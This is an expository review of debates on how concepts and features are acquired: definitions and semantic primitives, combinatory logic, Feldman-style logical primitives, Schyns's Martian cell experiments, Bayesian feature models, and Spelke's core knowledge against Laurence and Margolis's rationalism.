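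The best-known experiments are in *Against definitions*. They used the sentences "John killed Mary" and "John hit Mary", which both have a subject, a verb and an object on the surface. If the first means that John caused Mary to die, then at a deeper level "Mary" is the subject of "die", and is grammatically more distant from "John" than in the second. Fodor, Garrett and colleagues asked people to rate how closely related two words in a sentence seemed.

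They first checked that such ratings could pick up differences not visible on the surface of a sentence. The ratings distinguished "John ate an apple", which relates John to an actual apple, from "John wanted an apple", which may not, and "All of the men left" from "None of the men left". They then tested whether KILL means CAUSE TO DIE. If it does, people should have rated "John" and "Mary" as less closely related in the sentence about killing, but there was no detectable difference.

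Pitt (1999), in *In defense of definitions*, thinks the earlier paper didn't deserve the credit other researchers gave it for "sounding the death knell" for the view that word meanings have parts. A test that finds no effect is informative only if it could have detected one, and the sentences about apples and departing men differ for reasons unrelated to definitions. The ratings might reflect those differences but not the parts of KILL. Pitt proposes instead asking people about redundant phrases such as "male father" and measuring whether their response times vary with the supposed complexity of the words.

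Some later results fit the view that word meanings have parts. Silvia Gennari and David Poeppel reported in 2003 that people read verbs for events more slowly than verbs for states, as one would expect if event verbs have more complex meanings. It still seems unlikely that people unpack a full definition every time they use a word. But this is only weak evidence that the parts don't exist, because someone who has used KILL for years may well treat it as a single unit, even if she first built it from other concepts.

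Much evidence also suggests that people don't usually sort things by checking a list of conditions. They are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a chicken is, and they make fewer mistakes about robins. In a 1978 study described in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people questions such as whether an olive is a fruit, then asked them again, and found that individuals changed their answers for some items. Psychologists took such results as support for prototype theory, which holds that a concept lists features its members tend to have.

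Typicality effects don't rule out definitions. Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though "odd number" has a clear definition. Prototypes are also poor building blocks. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is a goldfish, and it is hard to see how anyone could work that out from the typical pet and the typical fish.

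### What grammar reveals about verbs

Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff think that a word's meaning can have parts even if the word has no neat definition. Much of their evidence comes from how verbs behave in sentences.

English speakers say "pour water into the glass" but not "pour the glass with water", and "fill the glass with water" but not "fill water into the glass". In his 1989 book *Learnability and Cognition*, Pinker explains this by what the verbs mean. "Pour" specifies how the water moves, while "fill" specifies what happens to the glass, and the object of an English verb tends to be the thing affected in the way the verb specifies. "Spill" and "drip" follow the same pattern as "pour", and "cover" follows the same pattern as "fill".

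Pinker and his colleagues tested this with made-up verbs. They showed children and adults someone moving things to a new place. In some scenes the striking part was how the things moved, and in others it was a change in the place where they ended up. When the destination changed, people were more likely to make it the object of the new verb. Because the verbs were new, they can't have been copying other speakers. Grammar evidently responds to aspects of meaning such as movement and change of state.

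Jackendoff points out that we use the same words for quite different subjects. A train goes from Leeds to York, an inheritance goes to Philip, and a traffic light goes from green to red. He takes this to show that all three thoughts contain one abstract concept GO. He also offers an explanation for why definitions are missing. Climbing usually involves going up and clambering with one's limbs. Bill can climb down a ladder, which is clambering without going up, and a plane can climb to 30,000 feet without having any limbs. But a plane can't climb down, because at least one part of CLIMB has to be present, even though neither is necessary on its own.

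Pitt draws the same distinction between having parts and having a definition. He thinks that even BLUE may contain COLOURED, although nobody can name its other parts. Fodor holds instead that one concept can imply another without containing it, so POUR and SPILL might both imply movement and still be primitive. Pitt objects that this leaves too much unexplained. If FATHER contains MALE and PARENT, we can see why "male father" is redundant and why every father is a parent, whereas Fodor has to treat these as separate brute facts.

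Pinker's experiments are the most persuasive evidence here, but they don't fully support the building blocks model. They show that verbs share some broad components, but not what distinguishes pouring from dripping. The stock of primitives is not enough to build POUR unless it also supplies that part of the meaning.

### A list of 65 primitives

The Natural Semantic Metalanguage is the fullest proposal about what the primitives are. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka started it in 1972 with a list of 14, which she and Cliff Goddard have since expanded to about 65 "semantic primes". These include I, YOU, SOMEONE, DO, HAPPEN, WANT, KNOW, GOOD, BAD, BECAUSE, NOT, BEFORE, INSIDE and LIVE. Wierzbicka and Goddard claim that every language can express all of the primes, and that the primes are enough to paraphrase the meaning of any other word.

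They call such a paraphrase an explication. Goddard's explication of "someone X killed someone Y" goes roughly like this:

- X did something to Y;
- because of this, something happened to Y at the same time;
- because of this, something happened to Y's body;
- because of this, after this Y was not living any more.

The first two lines exclude Katz's gunsmith, who did something to a gun and not to the sheriff. But they also seem to exclude some real killers, such as a woman who leaves a poisoned cake for her neighbour and is miles away when he eats it and dies, because nothing happened to him when she left the cake. So even a careful explication can be open to the same kind of counterexample as CAUSE TO DIE.

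To test a prime, researchers look for a way of expressing it in each language and check that it works in certain basic sentences, such as "I want to do this" or "something bad happened to me". The expression doesn't have to be a separate word, and it can have other meanings. In Yankunytjatjara, an Aboriginal language of Australia, the verb *kulini* can mean either "think" or "hear". Goddard argues that these are two distinct meanings because they occur in different grammatical constructions. A prime is also removed from the list if someone can explain it in simpler terms without the explanation being circular.

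Some linguists dispute that every language has words for all of Wierzbicka's proposed primes. Jürgen Bohnemeyer argues that Yucatec Maya has no words for BEFORE and AFTER, and that its speakers convey the order of events in other ways. Daniel Everett reports that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no word for ALL, though Wierzbicka rejects his analysis. Such disputes are hard to resolve because a researcher who can't find a word for a prime can often say that the prime is a second meaning of some other word. That may be true in a particular case, but allowing this explanation makes the general claim difficult to refute.

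The paraphrases can also become very long, so Goddard and Wierzbicka allow them to use some intermediate concepts, such as WATER and HANDS, which need paraphrases of their own. Even if all languages have words for the 65 primes, this wouldn't show that the primes are innate or that people build other concepts from them. Everyone has a body, wants things and lives among other people, so everyone might learn the same basic concepts.

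### Building everything from two operators

A much smaller stock is enough if the primitives don't have to be concepts that anyone would recognise. The logician Moses Schönfinkel showed this in the 1920s with combinatory logic, a system for combining functions. It needs only two operators, S and K, with these rules, where the arrow means "turns into":

```
K x y    →  x
S x y z  →  x z (y z)
```

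K keeps the first thing it receives and discards the second. S takes three things, gives the third to each of the first two, and then applies one result to the other. Brackets show what belongs together, and otherwise you read from left to right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Combinatory Logic* shows, S K K is an operator that gives back whatever you put into it:

```
S K K x  →  K x (K x)  →  x
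```

With enough copies of S and K you can write any program that a computer could run, including ones that do logic. Wolfram, in *Combinators*, lets K stand for TRUE, S K for FALSE and S S K for AND. The operator comes first, so "true and false" is S S K followed by K and then S K:

```
S S K K (S K)  →  S K (K K) (S K)
               →  K (S K) (K K (S K))
               →  S K
```

The result is FALSE, as it should be. Neither S nor K has anything to do with logic by itself. Piantadosi uses K for FALSE and K K for TRUE, with a different expression for AND, which also works. An expression counts as TRUE because of how it interacts with the other expressions.

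Piantadosi proposes that minds might learn concepts in this way. His computer program takes a set of facts, for example that spring follows winter and summer follows spring, and searches for combinations of S and K that reproduce them all, favouring those that are short and run quickly. In one test, it learned how two positive and two negative magnets attract and repel each other. Given one new fact, that an unfamiliar object attracts one of the negative magnets, the program assigned the object the same expression as the positive magnets and so correctly predicted how it would interact with the rest.

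This shows that a learner can acquire AND and NOT without starting with any logical concepts. Children might learn them this way, since Piantadosi cites evidence that those under three don't seem to reason "it's here or there, and it's not here, so it's there". But the program is not a realistic model of how a child learns, because it receives error-free facts already divided into symbols, and the search probably becomes exponentially harder as the number of symbols grows. Piantadosi doesn't claim that people search this way.

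### Which primitives do people have?

Piantadosi also doesn't claim that people have S and K in their heads. Infinitely many other sets of operators can do exactly the same things, and Rule and Piantadosi note that some contain only one operator.

Ordinary logic gives a simpler example. "A NAND B" means that A and B are not both true. NAND alone can replace AND, OR and NOT. For example, NOT A is A NAND A, and A AND B is (A NAND B) NAND (A NAND B). So a learner with SMALL, RED and NAND could form the same sixteen concepts for sorting buttons and balls as a learner with SMALL, RED, AND, OR and NOT.

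A successful analysis of every English word would show that a certain stock of primitives is sufficient, but not that people have those primitives, because other stocks would also be sufficient. Anyone looking for the basic features of an artificial network faces a similar problem. Researchers who model concept learning often choose a convenient set. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, for example, starts with operations for counting an object's spots and stripes and for adding and multiplying, and says that these were chosen for explanatory convenience.

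The choice does affect how long each concept is, however:

| Concept | With AND, OR and NOT | With NAND only |
|---|---|---|
| Not both red and small | NOT (RED AND SMALL): 4 symbols | RED NAND SMALL: 3 symbols |
| Red but not small | RED AND (NOT SMALL): 4 symbols | (RED NAND (SMALL NAND SMALL)) NAND (RED NAND (SMALL NAND SMALL)): 11 symbols |

Suppose two concepts are about equally long when written with AND, OR and NOT, but the second is eight symbols longer when written with only NAND. If people learn shorter concepts faster, someone with AND, OR and NOT should find the two about equally easy, while someone with only NAND should find the second much harder. If learners consider a concept half as likely for every extra symbol it contains, the NAND learner would start out thinking the second concept 2⁸ = 256 times less likely than the first, and would need correspondingly more evidence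 to accept it. Researchers could also learn about people's primitives from their mistakes, because people who have seen only a few examples will tend to guess whichever rule is shortest in the primitives they have.

In a classic 1961 experiment, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins had people learn rules that divided eight objects into two groups of four. The objects differed in three ways, such as size, colour and shape. The hardest rule was one like "exactly one or all three of LARGE, RED and ROUND". Stating it with AND, OR and NOT requires mentioning the properties at least ten times. In 2000 Jacob Feldman found that the length of the shortest such formula is a good guide to how hard people find many concepts of this kind.

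But suppose people also had a primitive IFF, where "A IFF B" means that A and B are both true or both false. They could then express the hardest rule as (LARGE IFF RED) IFF ROUND, which mentions each property only once. No rule that depends on all three properties could be shorter, so this rule should have been one of the easier ones. Its difficulty suggests that people don't have IFF as a primitive, or at least don't use it as readily as AND.

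Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman applied this approach on a larger scale in their 2016 paper *The Logical Primitives of Thought*. They measured how people's answers changed as they learned a wide range of rules about shapes, and worked out which set of primitives best predicted the results. The best set contained more logical operators than a learner strictly needs, along with words like "all" and "some" for groups of objects. Different sets of primitives therefore make different predictions, even when they can express the same concepts.

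These operators may still not be primitive in Fodor's sense. The experiments tested adults, and a concept may be short for an adult only because she has used it so often that she now treats it as one symbol. Learning times can show which building blocks people use, but not whether they were born with them.

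## Can experience create new perceptual features?

A perceptual feature is a property of a stimulus that a person's perceptual system represents and uses to categorise things. The people in Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins's experiment could see the size, colour and shape of the objects from the start, so experiments like this can't show where such features come from. Some features seem to take practice to see. Schyns (1996), in *Diagnostic Recognition*, points out that people learning to read chest X-rays can't always see the telltale signs, even when someone tells them what to look for. If training gives them new features, the stock of perceptual primitives isn't fixed, but it may be fixed if training only teaches them to use features they already had.

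### Recognition by components

The psychologist Irving Biederman proposed in 1987 that people recognise objects by dividing them into simple volumes from a fixed set of 36, which he called geons. They include bricks, cones and cylinders. A mug is a cylinder with a bent tube attached to its side. If the tube arches over the top instead, the object is a bucket.

According to this theory, recognition by components, the visual system first detects properties of edges that rarely arise by accident, such as being straight or parallel. These properties persist through most changes of viewpoint, which is why a telephone still looks like a telephone when someone turns it. The visual system uses them to identify the geons, then compares the geons and their arrangement with descriptions in memory.

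This small set of 36 geons can form many objects. Austerweil (2012), in *Constructing flexible feature representations using nonparametric Bayesian inference*, counts five relations between geons in the theory. If any two geons can join in all five ways, there are 36 × 5 × 36 = 6,480 possible two-part objects. Joining a third geon to the second in the same way gives more than a million three-part objects.

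Biederman also found in experiments that when he deleted lines from drawings of objects, people had particular trouble recognizing the objects if they couldn't recover the geons from the remaining lines. This suggests that people use something like geons, but it doesn't show that geons are innate, because people who grow up among furniture and crockery might learn that such volumes are useful.

The theory does worse with natural objects. People can tell one human face from another, and a Jonagold apple from a Cox, even though the large parts are much the same in each case. The theory can also give different descriptions to two things in the same category.

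### Too coarse or too fine

Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998) argue in *The development of features in object concepts* that every fixed set of features has one of two problems. If the features are complex enough to be useful, they will miss distinctions that nobody planned for. For example, one model of reading identifies a capital A from two diagonal bars and a horizontal one. Those bars work well for letters but are a clumsy way to tell one ellipse from another. A designer could add curves, but some later task would need other features.

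The alternative is to start with features as small as pixels. Pixels capture every visible difference between two images. But a property such as symmetry doesn't belong to any particular pixels, and a learner would have to find it among an enormous number of possible patterns. If we divide each dimension of a space into ten parts, a line has 10 cells, a square has 100 and a cube has 1,000. An image with *n* pixels is a point in an *n*-dimensional space, which has 10ⁿ cells, and almost all of them will be empty however many images the learner sees. A learner with no built-in preferences will also pick up accidents of lighting and position before it finds what the members of a category have in common.

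Pixels are like the operators S and K, which can express everything but require very long descriptions of most useful concepts. Schyns and colleagues accept that a learner could in principle extract any visual category from pixels. They object to pixels on practical grounds, so people could still start with pixel-like primitives and some good biases about how to combine them.

One view is that people sometimes create features when they need them. In fixed-space learning, a person can represent a new category with features they already have. In flexible-space learning, they have to add a new one. Rodet and Schyns (1994), in *Learning Features of Representation in Conceptual Context*, illustrate this with a Martian who has never seen anything made on Earth. The Martian first learns about drinking glasses and acquires a feature for their cylindrical shape. It then learns about mugs, which also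 have a cylindrical part, so it needs a new feature, the handle, to tell them from glasses. A Martian who saw mugs first might store the whole shape of a mug as one feature and add the cylinder only after seeing glasses. Both Martians could tell glasses from mugs perfectly, but they would use different features to do it.

### The Martian cells

Rodet and Schyns tested this idea with pictures of "Martian cells". Each picture was a grey circle containing dark blobs, blurred to look like a microscope image. Every cell in category X contained a blob of a certain shape, *x*. Every cell in category XY contained *x* joined to another blob, *y*. The other blobs in each cell had random shapes.

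Twenty students in Grenoble learned the two categories, some starting with X and some with XY. They saw ten cells from each category for one second each, and had to classify four test cells correctly before moving on. They then classified 20 new cells: four from X, four from XY, eight containing only random blobs, and four "X-Y" cells in which *x* and *y* were present but did not touch.

Learning order made little difference to how accurately students classified X and XY cells. Students who learned X first classified 97% of X cells correctly, compared with 94% for those who learned XY first, and both groups scored 81% on XY cells. But the X-first students tended to call the X-Y cells XY, while the XY-first students tended to call them X. When asked to circle the parts they had seen during the experiment, the X-first students circled both *x* and *y*, while the XY-first students mostly circled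 *x*.

This was a small experiment, and the XY-first students had never needed to notice *y* on its own. They may simply have ignored it. Schyns and Rodet (1997), in *Categorization creates functional features*, dealt with this problem by adding a third category, Y, whose members contained *y* without *x*. One group learned X, then Y, then XY. The other learned XY, then X, then Y. At the end everyone could reliably classify new cells from all three categories, so everyone could see both blobs and knew that both mattered. The groups still disagreed about the X-Y cells:

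| Order of learning | Usual answer when *x* and *y* are apart | Features that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, XY | XY | *x* and *y* |
| XY, X, Y | X or Y | *xy*, *x* and *y* |

This is surprising if category learning only adjusts the importance of features that everyone already has. By the end, both groups had learned the same categories from the same kinds of cells, so the same features should have been important to both. Schyns and Rodet propose that the first group already had *x* and *y* when they saw XY, and understood it as a cell with both. The second group saw XY when they had no reason to divide the joined blob, so they learned it as a single feature. They later learned *x* and *y* as well, but a cell with the two blobs apart did not contain the feature they used for XY. Simulations with artificial neural networks also favoured these two sets of features.

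A related experiment is harder to interpret. Two groups learned a category XYZ, defined by three joined blobs, after learning either X and XY or X and Y. The first group should have needed a new feature *z* to tell XYZ from XY, while the second could use *x* and *y*. But Schyns and colleagues report that the second group, and not the first, distinguished XY cells from XYZ cells. This is the opposite of what their explanation predicts, though it may just be an error in the article.

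Training also appears to change how people divide objects into parts. In experiments by Schyns and Gregory Murphy, people saw lumpy "Martian rocks" and at first disagreed about what the parts were. After learning to categorise the rocks, they tended to outline the parts that defined the categories. People usually divide a shape where its surface curves inwards, but here the categories influenced them more than the curves did.

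### Creation or derivation?

The students who learned XY first may not have had a feature *xy*. They could have used *x*, *y* and the relation TOUCHING, and decided that an XY cell needs all three. The groups would then differ in how they combined old features, but we would still have to explain why the order of learning affected whether students required the blobs to touch.

Hummel and Kellman (1998), in *Finding the Pope in the pizza*, press this objection by asking what it means to say that a feature can't be derived from earlier ones. If it means that the visual system could not compute the feature from anything it already represented, they think the claim is absurd, because the visual system must compute everything we see from the signals it gets from the eyes.

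A more modest claim is that the new feature is not a weighted sum of old ones. Suppose *a* and *b* can each be 0 or 1, and we want to detect when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* separates these cases from the others. But if we add a feature *h* that is 1 only when *a* + *b* reaches 2, then *a* + *b* − 2*h* is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The feature *h* is useful and in some sense new, but it is still an ordinary combination of *a* and *b*. Artificial neural networks routinely learn features like this, so Hummel and Kellman consider this version of the claim "interesting, but not earth-shattering".

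Hummel and Kellman are more interested in abstract properties such as being square. A list of all the patterns that squares have ever produced on someone's retina would not define squareness, because the next square might produce a new pattern. Much of the list, such as the squares' positions, would also be irrelevant to being square. Discovering that experience can teach people to see such a property would be important, but Hummel and Kellman knew of no one who had shown how it happens.

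The psychologist Cyril Latimer, in another commentary on Schyns and colleagues, objected that we can't call a feature "new" until we have said what the old features are. For example, symmetry can be derived from a list of the strokes in a letter only if the list includes their positions. Similarly, the visual system might have special detectors for curves, or it might work out a curve from many short straight lines that lie along it. Latimer thought the evidence favoured the second. He suspected that any property that can't be derived from one way of dividing an object can be derived from another. He suggested that the brain may learn a better way to divide the object.

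Schyns and colleagues admit that a feature nobody has yet created is hard to distinguish from one that exists but has no influence on behaviour. They argue, however, that a fixed set would have to contain an implausible number of unused features. Thomas Palmeri, who works on formal models of categorisation, objected that psychologists had once thought it implausible that people store individual examples of a category, but models based on this idea later became some of the most successful in the field.

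### Imprinting

In their response to these commentaries, Schyns and colleagues accept that people make many new features by joining old ones, as when they come to see two bars as a T. But they think a feature can also come directly from the sensory signal. They imagine a Martian whose visual system is like dough. On its first day, a teddy bear leaves its shape in the dough. The Martian has no features for ears or paws from which to build the bear, but it can cut round the outline and keep the whole shape as one feature. If it later meets a similar bear with different ears, it can divide the shape further. Schyns and colleagues call this imprinting.

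On this account, pixels are like the dough. Shapes appear in them, but a pixel is not itself a shape, just as the bits in Rule and Piantadosi's example are not letters. The Martian needs some unlearned principles about where to cut, such as a preference for closed and smooth outlines. These principles are not a list of shapes, but they affect what the Martian can learn, much as the template does in Laurence and Margolis's account of how a child learns ZEBRA.

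A defender of fixed primitives can answer that the pixels are the primitives. Schyns and colleagues accept that every visual feature can be reduced to activity in the retina, so the dispute is partly about words. But a set of pixels is a much weaker proposal than a set of geons, because it rules out hardly any visual categories and doesn't predict which categories people will find natural. A theory that starts from pixels still has to explain how experience turns them into features that people can use.

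Schyns and colleagues also offer a physical example against Fodor's claim that learning can't increase what a system can represent. In the 1950s Gordon Pask built a device from platinum electrodes in a solution of metal salts. Electric current made metal threads grow between the electrodes, and Pask directed their growth by choosing where the current went. Within half a day the threads could become sensitive to sound or to a magnetic field. With more time the device could tell a tone of 50 cycles per second from one of 100, although it had started with no way to detect pitch. The growth responded to the task, unlike a change caused by a lucky blow to the head. This weakens the objection Fodor might make, that the device grew physically and did not learn.

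Schyns and colleagues suggest testing for new features in people with priming, the effect by which seeing something makes it briefly easier to recognise again. Seeing *xy* should prime both *x* and *y* if people perceive it as a combination of the two blobs, but might prime neither if they perceive it as a single feature. This is a good test of how people analyse *xy* now, but it is less helpful for finding out where the feature came from. They also say that a feature made by joining old ones need not prime its parts, so a joined feature and an imprinted one could give the same result.

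A stronger test would begin with a precise list of the features people already have and the ways they can combine them. Researchers would then have to find a category that no such combination could pick out, and show that people can learn it anyway. The Martian cell experiments don't meet this standard, because curves and positions that people could already see might be enough to describe the blobs.

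### Inferring features without fixing their number

It is easier to study how experience selects features than to prove that it creates them. In an experiment by Richard Shiffrin and Nancy Lightfoot, people searched for one of four objects among copies of the other three. Each object consisted of three line segments inside a rectangle, from a total of six segments, here labelled *a* to *f*:

| Object | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* | *f* |
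|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | |
| 2 | | ✓ | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| 3 | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 4 | ✓ | | | | ✓ | ✓ |

After long practice, people suddenly became much better at the task. The improvement did not carry over to new objects made from the same segments, which suggests they had come to see each object as a single unit.

Austerweil and Griffiths, in *Analyzing human feature learning as nonparametric Bayesian inference*, explain why this might be sensible. Their model is nonparametric, meaning it does not fix the number of features in advance. It searches for the most probable description of a set of images. A description consists of a picture of each feature and a table showing which objects have it. By Bayes' rule, its probability depends on how well it reproduces the images and on how probable it was before the model received them.

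The prior probability of the table comes from the Indian buffet process, in which objects are like customers and features are like dishes. Customers tend to choose dishes that earlier customers chose, but they can also try new ones, and the buffet never runs out. With the model's setting for how many features to expect at 1, a feature that *m* out of *N* objects have contributes this factor:

(*N* − *m*)! (*m* − 1)! / *N*!

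In a simplified version of the model, an image has only six pixels, one for each segment, and a feature's picture includes any given pixel with probability 0.2. If each of the four objects is a feature, each feature belongs to one object and contributes a factor of 3! × 0! / 4! = 1/4. Its picture includes three pixels and leaves out three, which has probability 0.2³ × 0.8³ ≈ 0.0041. Multiplying these factors for all four features gives (1/4 × 0.0041)⁴, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹².

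If the segments are the features, each belongs to two objects and contributes 2! × 1! / 4! = 1/12. Each segment's picture has probability 0.2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.066. Multiplying these values across all six segments gives about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Segments and whole objects reproduce the objects equally well as features, so whole objects are about 41 times as probable under the model.

Suppose instead that the learner sees all 20 objects that can be made from three of the six segments. Describing them as wholes takes 20 features, while describing them by their segments still takes six. The same calculation now favours the segments by about 10²⁹ to 1. Austerweil and Griffiths got the same reversal with realistic images. Their model learned whole objects from Shiffrin and Lightfoot's set and segments from the set of 20.

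Austerweil later extended the model to the Martian cells. A version that processed all the cells together found *x* and *y* regardless of their order. Another version processed the cells one at a time, without revising its descriptions of earlier cells. It learned *xy* as a single feature if XY came first, and its results for the X-Y cells matched people's answers. So the order effect could arise because people don't revise their first analysis of what they have seen.

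This version of the model had no information about categories, and Austerweil suggests that people might have learned the same features just by looking at the cells. Perruchet and Vinter (1998) also argue that people can form new features without being told which category anything belongs to. They think such features are a by-product of paying attention. If they are right, Schyns and colleagues may be correct that people learn features but wrong to give categories such a central role.

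The model doesn't show that a mind can create a feature from nothing. Six pixels allow 2⁶ = 64 possible pictures, and the model could represent all of them from the start. Learning can increase the number of features in use, but the set of possible features is fixed beforehand. Fodor would call this kind of learning belief fixation. Austerweil accepts that, if we look only at the problem a learner has to solve, creating a feature is no different from giving weight to one that had none. To tell the two apart, we would need to know how the brain carries out the learning.

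### Changes in perception and the brain

Some skills that seem to require new features depend on knowing where to look. Experts can sort about 1,400 newly hatched chicks an hour by sex with 98% accuracy. Untrained people do barely better than chance with photographs of chicks, but Biederman and Margaret Shiffrar found in 1987 that they did about as well as the experts after being told which feature to look for. At least some of the experts' long training must go into finding a feature that anyone can see.

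Other training seems to change perception itself. Robert Goldstone taught people to categorise squares by size or brightness, then asked them whether two squares were identical. They had become better at noticing differences in whichever property they had used, especially near the boundary between the categories. This training improved a feature they already had, but Goldstone also found that people could learn to attend to a colour's brightness separately from its saturation, or vividness, which most adults find hard.

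Studies with unfamiliar dimensions are a better test, because people can't have practised using those dimensions. Fabian Soto and F. Gregory Ashby describe research suggesting that when people learn to categorise objects along a completely new dimension, they become better at noticing differences along it and at separating it from other dimensions. This is among the strongest behavioural evidence for learned features, although people may have built the dimension from simpler properties.

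Experience can also make people treat separate parts as a whole. Pepper Williams, Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr report experiments with "Greebles", invented creatures that all have the same arrangement of parts. People could tell individual Greebles apart almost immediately. Over ten hours of training they kept getting faster, even after they had almost stopped making mistakes. Trained people, unlike beginners, were also worse at recognising one part of a Greeble when the other parts had moved. The training apparently changed which features they used, even though their original features were enough to tell Greebles apart.

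Recordings of brain activity can help show whether such changes affect perception or only people's decisions. Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025) had previously trained people to categorise images using features spread across the whole picture. Afterwards, members of the same category looked more alike to them, and members of different categories less alike. The size of this effect correlated with changes in an early part of the brain's electrical response, which the researchers associate with perception. In a 1996 study by Manfred Fahle and Michael Morgan, practice at a fine visual discrimination changed brain activity within a tenth of a second of the stimulus appearing. The change was centred over the primary visual cortex, where visual processing in the cortex begins. Such early effects are hard to explain if people have only learned which answer to give, but they could still come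 from existing detectors that have become more sensitive or formed new connections.

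## How rich is the stock of concepts a learner starts with?

The students in the Martian cell experiments had about twenty years of visual experience, so studying them can't show what a learner starts with. To find out, researchers study infants, or animals whose experience they have controlled since birth. They also train artificial networks that start without any concepts and see how much they learn. Both kinds of research inform the dispute between rationalists and empiricists over how much of the acquisition base is abstract or specialised.

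### Six systems of core knowledge

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has proposed the best-known list. In *What Babies Know* (2022), she argues that infants start with six systems of core knowledge, each of which represents one part of the world:

| System | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Objects | Bodies that hold together, move on continuous paths and affect one another only on contact |
| Places | The layout of the surroundings, with its distances and directions |
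| Number | Roughly how many things there are |
| Forms | The shapes of things |
| Agents | Beings that act to reach goals |
| Social beings | Beings that engage with others and share their experiences |

Spelke thinks that many other animals have similar systems. People go further because language helps children combine representations from different systems into new concepts.

In a classic 1983 experiment on the object system, Philip Kellman and Spelke showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the infants grew bored, the experimenters removed the block and showed them either a whole rod or two short pieces separated by a gap. Infants tend to look longer at something new, and these infants looked longer at the two pieces, so they had apparently seen a single rod behind the block. When Alan Slater and his colleagues tested newborns in 1990,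 they found the opposite, which suggests that babies learn to fill in the hidden part. But Eloisa Valenza and her colleagues found in 2006 that newborns do see one rod if it moves in jumps, which they may detect more easily than smooth motion. Slater's newborns may have failed only because they couldn't see the motion well enough.

Core knowledge is abstract but contains little detail. For example, Spelke (2024), in *Response to commentaries on What Babies Know*, notes that infants' object representations don't distinguish a toy duck from a shoe. She counts a system as innate if it works the first time an infant gets usable information about the things it applies to. Other rationalists also count abilities that mature later without learning, which is one reason their lists are longer than hers.

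### Is six too few?

Margolis and Laurence agree that infants have innate abstract representations in all six areas. They object that Spelke looks only for more systems of the same type, when the acquisition base might contain many other things, such as biases of attention, links between systems, specialised motivations, or a representation that belongs to no system. Another example would be the template with which a child might learn ZEBRA.

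Spelke keeps the list of innate concepts short because of what she calls the curse of a compositional mind: the more concepts a learner has, the more combinations there are to consider. There are 120 ways to choose three concepts from 10, but 161,700 ways to choose three from 100. An infant with too many innate concepts might never reach the right hypothesis.

Margolis and Laurence reply that starting with fewer concepts doesn't solve the problem of having too many hypotheses to search. A learner with only sensory concepts can also combine them endlessly, and she may never reach the right hypothesis because she can't express it. Adults have far more concepts than infants but still learn. (Adults have also spent years finding out which concepts are worth trying together, so an infant would need some unlearned substitute for that experience.) Margolis and Laurence think learners need a richer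 acquisition base, with principles that restrict which concepts they apply to which problems.

They also think a learner can't acquire some concepts without having something similar to begin with. It is hard to see how someone who could represent only how things are would ever form the idea of what might have been, or even see the point of it.

Spelke concludes that representations of possibility may well be innate, but that they build on the core system for places. Her evidence comes partly from rats, whose brains have place cells that each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When a rat finds its usual path blocked, it pauses, and its place cells fire in sequences that correspond to different routes to the goal. The background activity in its brain differs from that during a real journey, which may help the rat avoid mistaking a plan for a memory. Spelke also cites evidence of such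 sequences in animals that have never taken any action.

This is quite a large concession to Margolis and Laurence. Spelke says that this kind of planning also requires ways to simulate actions, search through the options, and tell simulation from reality. If people don't learn these abilities, they also belong in the acquisition base, and none of them is on her list of six.

Other critics wanted Spelke to add systems for liquids and sand, for morality, or for group membership and dominance. She is open to some of these but doubts that morality is innate, partly because infants come to prefer helpful characters only gradually. Another reason is that whether it is good to push someone up a hill depends on why you do it, and she thinks core systems can't readily distinguish two interpretations of the same visible action.

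Whether core representations are concepts is also controversial. Some philosophers count a representation as a concept only if the thinker can combine it freely with all her other concepts. Spelke's core systems work largely independently of one another, so their contents would fail this test. Margolis and Laurence rightly consider this irrelevant to whether Spelke is a rationalist, since the acquisition base she proposes is abstract and specialised either way. But it matters for the building blocks model, because if core representations are not concepts, a baby could start with all six systems and still have to acquire every primitive concept she will ever use.

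### Seven arguments for a rich start

In *The Building Blocks of Thought*, Laurence and Margolis defend rationalism with seven arguments:

1. **Early development.** Infants have abstract representations before they have had much chance to learn them.
2. **Animals.** Other species have specialised learning systems, so people probably do too.
3. **Universality.** People share some concepts in spite of very different experiences.
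4. **Initial representational access.** Learners can't start to acquire some concepts unless they can already represent something of the kind, as in the case of possibility.
5. **Neural wiring.** The brain's organisation changes less with experience than an empiricist would expect.
6. **Prepared learning.** People and animals learn some things much more readily than others.
7. **Cognitive and behavioural quirks.** Minds have oddities that general learning from experience doesn't explain.

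Desert ants navigate with a specialised learning system. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, describes how a Saharan ant wanders in search of food, then walks straight home across featureless sand. It keeps a running total of how far it has gone in each direction, using the sun for direction and its steps for distance. The way squirrels bury nuts is an example of a quirk. Margolis and Laurence report that Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone, without solid objects to handle. When he gave them nuts indoors, they tried to dig in the solid floor, then made covering and patting motions over the nuts, though there was no earth.

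Laurence and Margolis present the seven arguments together as one inference to the best explanation, so no single argument has to be conclusive. But the arguments are not fully independent. For example, if all babies see solid objects from their first day, general learning could explain both why babies understand objects early and why people everywhere understand them.

### The argument from universality

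The argument from universality starts from the observation that people in very different societies share certain concepts, even though they grow up with different languages, customs, landscapes and tools. If they had learned these concepts from experience by general methods, their different experiences should have led them to different concepts. So either the concepts are innate, or people have an innate mechanism that leads them to the same concepts from different experiences.

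For example, in 2006 Stanislas Dehaene, Véronique Izard, Pierre Pica and Spelke tested the Munduruku, an Amazonian people, on geometry. Many of them had little or no schooling. Each question had six pictures, five of which shared a geometric property, such as containing parallel lines. The Munduruku picked the odd one out about 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They evidently had not learned these distinctions from geometry lessons.

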